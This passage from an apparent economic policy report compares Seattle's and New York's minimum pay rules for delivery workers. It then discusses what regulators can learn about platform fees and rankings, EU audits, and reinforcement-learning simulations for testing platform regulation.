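Seattle's standard for delivery workers has the opposite weakness, because it does not cover the time they spend waiting for an order. Since January 2024, companies have had to pay at least 44 cents per minute plus 74 cents per mile for each delivery, or $5 if that is higher. A 20-minute, three-mile delivery therefore pays at least $11.02. The rates have since risen slightly.

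*Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) uses records from Gridwise, an app drivers use to track their earnings across platforms. It compares 377 regular drivers who had worked in and around Seattle with 908 who had worked elsewhere in Washington State. The comparison runs from about five months before the law until six months after it.

Base pay per delivery rose by $4.09, from $4.88, while tips fell by $1.51, from $5.13. Including later top-up payments, total pay per delivery rose by $3.56, or about a third. But drivers completed about 26% fewer deliveries a month. Monthly earnings rose in the first month and then returned to where they would have been without the law.

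The companies' responses partly explain this. DoorDash, Uber Eats and the grocery service Instacart added about $5 to each Seattle order. Uber Eats and Instacart, where tips fell most, also stopped asking for tips at checkout. An and colleagues calculate that drivers' monthly earnings would have risen if tips per delivery had stayed the same. They suspect that the companies may have removed the tip option partly to turn drivers against the law. If so, the long-term effect on tips could be smaller.

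The drivers do not seem to have gained free time either. Their hours on the apps did not clearly fall, although the estimates are imprecise. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, drivers waited about five minutes longer and travelled further between deliveries.

An and colleagues explain the result by free entry, meaning that anyone can start delivering. Suppose customers place 100 orders an hour, each order pays a driver $10, and 50 drivers share the orders equally. Each driver earns $20 an hour. A law then raises the pay to $13 per order, and orders fall to 90 an hour. If the same 50 drivers stay, each earns $23.40 an hour. But if other people can earn only $20 an hour elsewhere, they will start delivering too. Once there are 58 or 59 drivers, each earns about $20 an hour again and makes fewer deliveries.

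In this model, higher pay per delivery raises a driver's earnings only if entry is limited and orders fall by a smaller percentage than pay rises, so that total spending on drivers increases. New York's ride-hailing market was closer to meeting both conditions. The city had frozen most new licences for ride-hailing cars in 2018. An and colleagues cite an estimate that a 10% price rise there reduced trips by about 7%.

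The evidence for free entry in Seattle is suggestive. Within three months, drivers who had started after the law took effect were completing most of the deliveries in the data. But their deliveries grew no faster than newcomers' deliveries elsewhere in the state. Established drivers lost work while newcomers kept arriving at the usual rate.

### The case that Seattle's workers gained

The city disputes the conclusion that drivers gained nothing. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle’s App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026) uses records that the five largest companies must submit, covering 92,801 workers over 18 months. It finds that, counting time spent waiting, workers earned an average of $15.98 an hour after expenses, or $19.98 with tips. Estimates of pay before the law were as low as $3.17. According to GeekWire, the city says that previous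 analyses used incomplete or self-selected data.

The criticism of the Gridwise sample is fair, since it covers only about a tenth of drivers and includes too many who work long hours. Occasional drivers may have done better. An and colleagues found no fall in these drivers' deliveries. They estimated that these drivers' earnings rose by about 30% from a very small base, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

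But the city has no records from before the law. Its comparison with $3.17 combines different sources and methods, and it leaves out most of the change in tips, which by the city's account fell from as much as 48.8% of earnings before the law to about 14% afterwards. An and colleagues therefore provide better evidence of how much the law changed earnings, although the city's data are better evidence of what workers earn now.

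The argument about orders has the same problem. The city reports that weekly deliveries grew by 3.2% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, but the law was in force throughout both periods. DoorDash has cited an estimate that the law led to nearly a million fewer orders, according to KUOW's *Seattle says gig workers are earning more since 2022 minimum pay law*. The five companies complete about ten million deliveries a year in Seattle, so a million lost in a single year would be roughly a tenth of the market. Orders could have fallen by that much when the law took effect and still have grown by 3.2% afterwards.

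The city's figures suggest that crowding stopped getting worse. The number of workers grew by 2.8% between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025, about as fast as orders, and hourly pay before tips rose by about 4% after inflation.

### New York's minimum for delivery workers

New York City set its minimum pay for couriers high enough to cover waiting time as well as deliveries. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Delivery Worker Study* (2022) found that couriers earned $14.18 an hour, half of it from tips, and spent $3.06 of that on expenses. In December 2023, the city began enforcing a minimum of $17.96 an hour before tips, which it has since raised to $22.13.

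Before the rule took effect, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) predicted that apps would use couriers' time more efficiently, raising deliveries per hour from 1.6 to 2.5. The quarterly data show a large shift in that direction. The hours below come from DCWP, and the hourly earnings from its *New Report Shows Mayor Adams, Commissioner Mayuga Deliver for Delivery Workers* (2024). The other rows are calculated from these figures.

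| | Early 2023 | Early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on deliveries, per week | 787,000 | 908,000 |
| Hours waiting, per week | 912,000 | 560,000 |
| Share of time on deliveries | 46% | 62% |
| Earnings per hour, with tips | $11.72 | $19.26 |
| Total earnings per week | $19.9 million | $28.3 million |

Couriers as a group earned about 42% more while spending 14% less time on the apps. Their hourly earnings rose by 64%, more because they were busier than because they earned more per hour of delivery work.

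Not all workers shared in the gain. Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery Worker Minimum Wage Shows Promise … For Some, Data Shows* (2024) reports that some had their hours cut as the app companies looked for efficiencies. Waiting hours fell by 39%. Part of that drop was wasted time, but part was the hours of people who wanted work and could no longer log on. As with ride-hailing, average hourly earnings exclude anyone who cannot get onto the app.

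The apps also hid their tipping menus. LaborPress' *NYC Delivers Over $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January* reports a city estimate that this cost workers $550 million. Since 26 January 2026, the city has required apps to offer customers a tip option at checkout. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Delivery App Report* estimates that this rule had added $104 million to earnings by late July. The pay standard left tips out, the apps reduced them, and the city then made a rule about tips, which is the kind of revision Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. But couriers went without most of that money for two years.

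Hourly earnings with tips were $27.32 in the same report, up 161% from $10.48 in December 2023. That starting point exaggerates the increase, which is 93% when measured from the $14.18 in the city's 2022 study. Neither percentage accounts for inflation. Even so, a gain this large is hard to explain without the pay standard.

The effect on orders is less clear. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January*, New Yorkers now place 700,000 more orders a week than in December 2023. The rule evidently did not stop the market from growing, but with no comparison city, we cannot tell how much faster it would have grown without the rule.

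The contrast between the two cities fits how their rules treat waiting time. In Seattle, an extra driver waiting for orders costs the company nothing, so it has little reason to limit numbers, and drivers lose to waiting what they gain on each delivery. In New York, the company has to pay for waiting time, which gives it a reason to limit who can log on. Couriers who get work there earn considerably more, but a city can't tell how the rest are doing unless it counts the people the apps turn away.

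## What the regulator has to know

Every rule depends on information that a regulator may struggle to get, as with New York's locked-out couriers. Some rules require much more of this information than others.

### The number behind each rule

To cap a fee well, a regulator has to know the right level. To set a corrective tax, it has to know how much harm the fee does and how the platform will respond to the tax. To freeze the fee, it only has to look up past fees.

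Suppose a regulator wants the highest total welfare on the two-fee platform but can act only on the seller fee. The best seller fee is then about $1.87, which the regulator can achieve directly with a cap or indirectly with a tax. At $1.87, another dollar on the seller fee would cost buyers and sellers a combined $15.74 per period, so the regulator should tax the platform $15.74 for each dollar of the fee. But at the present fee of $4, the harm is $27 per dollar. If the regulator set the tax at that rate, the seller fee would fall to zero and welfare would be $440 instead of $460. To find the right rate, the regulator has to predict what fees the platform will charge under the tax and how much harm another dollar on the seller fee would do at that point.

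A regulator that doesn't know the platform's costs can also set a cap that lowers welfare. A $1 cap on the seller fee raises welfare from $432 to $456 when each match costs the platform $2. In a second city, where couriers earn more and each match costs $5, the same cap lowers welfare from $250 to $243, because the platform charges buyers $7 to make up for what sellers no longer pay, and too many buyers leave. When the regulator is unsure of the costs, it can use Weitzman's comparison of slopes to judge whether a tax or a cap is safer, but not to set the level of either.

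A freeze avoids these calculations because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the platform has already set the fees. The regulator still has to check that the platform did not raise them in anticipation. A freeze also preserves any problems with the old fees. Sullivan estimates, for example, that delivery platforms' preferred commissions are on average 84% higher than those that would maximise welfare.

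### One cap for many places

Sullivan puts the best commission at 23% in the county at the tenth percentile and 40% in the county at the ninetieth, so no uniform cap would suit every county. The 15% cap that most cities chose is too low in at least nine counties out of ten. Where the best commission is 40%, no cap can help, because platforms already charge less than that.

Near the best level, the loss from a wrong cap grows roughly with the square of the error. A single cap of 26% misses the best level by three percentage points in the first of these counties and by 14 in the second. If welfare is equally sensitive to commissions in both, the loss per order is about 20 times as large in the second county. This may partly explain why even the best single cap adds only six cents per order.

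A regulator setting a separate cap for each county would need to know how many platform orders replace direct ones, how much diners value a wider choice, and what it costs restaurants to join. The best commission is lower where the first two are high and the cost of joining is low. Nobody publishes these figures, but the number of restaurants per square mile is a rough guide, since the first two tend to be high in dense areas.

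Separate caps would also give platforms an incentive to list restaurants from whichever neighbouring city has the higher cap, as Li and Wang warn. One cap per metropolitan area would be a reasonable compromise, although it would still be wrong for some places within it.

### What a regulator can see

Fees are fairly easy to observe. Sullivan collected them by requesting delivery quotes, and Langenmayr and Muddasani used Amazon's published fee schedules. Charges set by auction are harder to check. In August 2026 the FTC (2026), the American consumer-protection agency, and 22 states sued Amazon for allegedly inflating prices in secret. According to the Jamaica Observer's *US regulator, 22 states accuse Amazon of ‘manipulating’ ad auctions* (2026), they allege that the company manipulated its advertising auctions and overcharged about 1.2 million customers by more than $20 billion. If they are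 right, each advertiser knew what it was paying but not how Amazon had set the price.

Matching is harder still. A restaurant that drops down the page cannot tell whether diners prefer its rivals, the rivals paid for their position, or the platform earns more from them. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists 15 objectives besides impartial advice that can shape a platform's recommendations, such as promoting its own products, selling prominent positions and keeping users on the site longer. Several of these can lead to the same ranking. So even with a complete record of what every buyer saw, a regulator would have to work out what the platform would have shown them under a different objective.

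Outsiders can learn something about a platform by testing it as buyers. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites an audit which found that Amazon's recommendations favoured its own brands over comparable products from other sellers. But the platform decides how much access testers get, and they cannot see the software that produces the rankings.

A regulator can sometimes measure the results of matching instead. Seattle requires delivery companies to submit records of workers' trips and pay. A city could also require monthly figures on how many orders go to independent restaurants and how many to chains. These figures would show a shift like the one Li and Wang had to infer from phone locations and card payments, though they would not explain why it happened.

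### What European law has revealed

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring platforms to explain their rankings. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main criteria behind their recommendations. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use a profile of the user, give regulators and approved researchers access to data, and undergo an independent audit every year. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the most powerful platforms from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies.

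The first audits revealed little about how the recommendations worked. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) studies the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from late 2024. The law requires platforms to let users change how they receive recommendations, and the auditors checked this very differently. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing a setting and concluded that the change had an effect, but did not report its size. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram confirmed that users could find and change the option, and their two reports are nearly identical. TikTok's auditors wrote that they could not get enough evidence to assess every change the company had made to its system during the period.

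TikTok received the negative conclusion, although the other platforms' auditors had shown little more than TikTok's had. A regulator that relied on these conclusions would penalise the company whose auditors were most open about what they could not check. The platforms also pay for their own audits, which gives auditors another reason to avoid awkward findings.

The explanations platforms give can be wrong too. Solarova and colleagues cite a test in which TikTok told users it was showing them a video because they had commented on similar ones. It gave this reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

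The auditors used methods from financial accounting, which check that a control exists and works on the day of the inspection. These methods suit a ledger better than a ranking system that keeps retraining. Solarova and colleagues propose creating simulated users and recording what the platform shows them. For a delivery platform, an inspector could run accounts in many postcodes and compare the listings every week. Small choices, such as session length, can affect the results, so the inspector would need to keep the method fixed and repeat the tests often.

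European Commission investigations have gone further than the audits. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search ranks Google's own services, including those for shopping, flights and hotels, more favourably than competitors' similar services. The Commission fined the company and ordered it to stop. It had opened the case 28 months earlier, less than three weeks after the rule began to apply to Google, and had sent four requests for information. In its 2025 compliance report, Google's parent company Alphabet maintained that it was already obeying the rule and had changed nothing since the previous year.

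The European Commission has also provisionally found that TikTok's recommendation system breaks the law by drawing users into "rabbit holes" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

These cases show that a determined regulator can establish how a ranking system behaves. But 28 months is much longer than the four days DoorDash needed to collect data for retraining its software. A ban on favouring one's own services also would not by itself stop a delivery platform from moving diners from independent restaurants to chains, because the platform owns neither.

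### Forecasting the response by simulating it

A regulator could test a rule on a simulated platform instead of waiting to see how a real one adapts. Forecasts based only on past data can fail because people and companies chose their past behaviour under the old rules, so patterns in that data may disappear when the rules change. Economists call this the Lucas critique. If the simulated participants learn, they can adapt to the new rule as real ones would.

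*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation in which both the workers and the government learn, which researchers call two-level learning. The workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The government sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally. The workers learn to maximise what they gain from after-tax income, less the effort of earning it, while the government learns to maximise a measure of social welfare.

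This kind of training is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. Zheng and colleagues therefore train the workers first. They phase in the penalty for effort and then the taxes, and expose the workers to random tax rates so that they learn to respond to many different ones. The government begins to learn in earnest only after that.

With four workers, the learned taxes raised welfare by 8% compared with a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which Zheng and colleagues had tuned to perform as well as it could. With ten workers, the gain was 2%. The workers also learned, without being programmed to, to avoid tax by moving income between years so that more of it fell into low tax brackets.

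The experiment also shows that past data can badly mislead someone setting a tax. Saez's formula requires an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. A standard statistical estimate from the simulated data was 0.87, but the formula produced the highest welfare with a value of about 3. Much of the difference arose because the workers affected one another. When a higher tax led the best builder to buy less wood and stone, the poorer workers who sold these materials also earned less. A platform has similar effects on its users, so a regulator that estimated each group's response separately could make the same mistake.

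Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for real policy, and the follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), does not endorse using its learned policies either. Rawat adds that the learned taxes are better only by the chosen measure of welfare, and only if people cannot respond in ways the model leaves out. For example, a platform that could sell prominent positions might defeat a rule that worked well in a simulation where such sales were impossible.

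### Waiting for the learners to settle

Brero, Mibuari and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, use a method that follows the order of a Stackelberg game more closely. Two sellers set prices with a simple form of reinforcement learning, which can lead them to keep prices high without any agreement. The platform tries to prevent this by setting a price limit and hiding any seller who exceeds it. It learns the rule for setting this limit in a loop:

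1. The platform fixes a rule, and the sellers learn to price under it for 50,000 steps. The platform receives no reward during this time.
2. The sellers stop learning. For 30 steps, the platform receives a reward equal to consumers' surplus at the prices the sellers have settled on.
3. The platform adjusts its rule, the sellers start learning again, and the loop repeats.

Training takes 50 million steps, or about 1,000 rounds, and runs in 18 hours on a single processor core. Over 50 runs, consumer surplus averaged approximately its maximum of 0.94, with both sellers visible and charging the lowest price that covered their costs. When Brero and colleagues instead rewarded the platform at every step, while the sellers were still adapting, it did no better than the best hand-designed rule. A regulator risks the same error if it judges a rule by its first few months, while sellers are still adapting.

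The method also worked when the platform could not see how the sellers were learning, which is encouraging for a regulator that cannot inspect a company's software. But the learned rules could fail when costs changed. A limit that suits sellers with a cost of 1 hides every seller when the cost rises to 1.67. Brero and colleagues made the rule more robust by having the sellers quote random prices 40% of the time while the reward was being measured. This worked only for rules that adjusted the limit to current prices. A fixed limit still failed, much as a fixed fee cap can when a platform's costs rise.

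In this experiment, the platform makes the rules and the sellers respond. To test its own rules this way, a regulator would take the platform's role, and the platform would take the sellers'. That would need far more computing. The platform trained for 30,000 runs under each rule, so 1,000 rounds of setting a rule and retraining the platform would take 30 million runs. Wang and colleagues instead tested a handful of rules that they had chosen themselves.

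A newer framework, *ADAGE* (Evans, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), could make such simulations more realistic. It also uses two levels of learning, but the upper level can adjust the simulation's settings as well as the policy. In one test, it adjusted how rationally the simulated traders behaved until their prices matched those from a laboratory experiment with people. A regulator could similarly adjust a platform model until a 15% commission cap raised consumer fees by as much as the real caps did, before using the model to test a new rule. Evans and colleagues do not guarantee that the learning will settle on the right answer.

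### A learned response may not be the best one

All of these methods assume that the simulated platform finds a response close to its most profitable one, but finding such a response may be very difficult. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best fees can be NP-hard even with one buyer and two periods, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Choosing the best matches is also hard, even in a single period with no fees. Ma explains that each match affects other buyers and sellers, so a platform cannot choose the best match for each buyer separately.

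These results concern the hardest cases, and Ma identifies some markets where the matching problem is easy. But the simulated platform can choose from 28,611 combinations of fees in each of 12 periods, which makes more than 10⁵³ possible sequences. Training covers only a tiny fraction of them. Wang and colleagues tried various training settings and kept those that earned the platform the most, which helps but does not guarantee that the platform found the best policy.

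A simulation can show that a rule fails more reliably than it can show that a rule works. If the simulated platform learns to get around a rule, a profitable way around it exists, at least in the model. If the platform finds none, there may still be one that the search missed, and a company with more data, more computing power and a staff of economists could find it later.

### How far to trust the platform simulation

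Wang and colleagues' results come from only two separately trained platforms. The welfare figures for best and learned matching, 973 and 989, have a reported error of about 5, but this measures only how much the test runs varied. Two trainings are too few to show how much the results would change with another. Zheng and colleagues used ten for their main results, and Brero and colleagues used 50.

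The model has one platform, ten buyers and ten sellers. A competing platform could draw users away when fees rise, so the simulation probably overstates how much a company with strong rivals can charge in a crisis. In the simulation, new sellers never replace those that go bankrupt. New restaurants would eventually open in a real city, so some of the damage that lasts in the simulation would be temporary there.

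Sellers in the simulation also cannot change their prices. In Sullivan's model of a commission cap, price changes were the response that cost restaurants the most, so the simulation is a poor guide to how much of the gain restaurants would keep.

Real platforms can adjust fees and matching together, which the simulated platform never learned to do. Wang and colleagues also leave fitting the model to data from real platforms for future work, so the exact numbers should not guide policy.

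The best-supported finding is that a platform responds to a cap on one fee by raising another. Sullivan found this after cities capped commissions, and so did Li and Wang, using different data. Their agreement on fees is more convincing because they disagree about direct orders.

The evidence on taxes supports only part of the simulation's result. Amazon's sellers and customers bore much of the cost of digital services taxes, but the taxed fees rose instead of falling, probably because Amazon has costs that the simulated platform lacks.

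In Sullivan's model, too, limiting what both sides pay works better than capping commissions alone. Agreement between two such different models is good reason to take the result seriously, but both provide predictions rather than field tests.

Only the simulation supports the claim that freezing fees while leaving matching unrestricted is beneficial. The closest field evidence, from cities that capped commissions only for independent restaurants, suggests the opposite, although the unequal rates for capped and uncapped restaurants probably explain much of the difference. There is also no field evidence for the predictions that a platform will raise its fees during a crisis and that cheap sellers will suffer most. A regulator with the power to demand delivery platforms' records from the 2020 lockdowns could use them to check both predictions.
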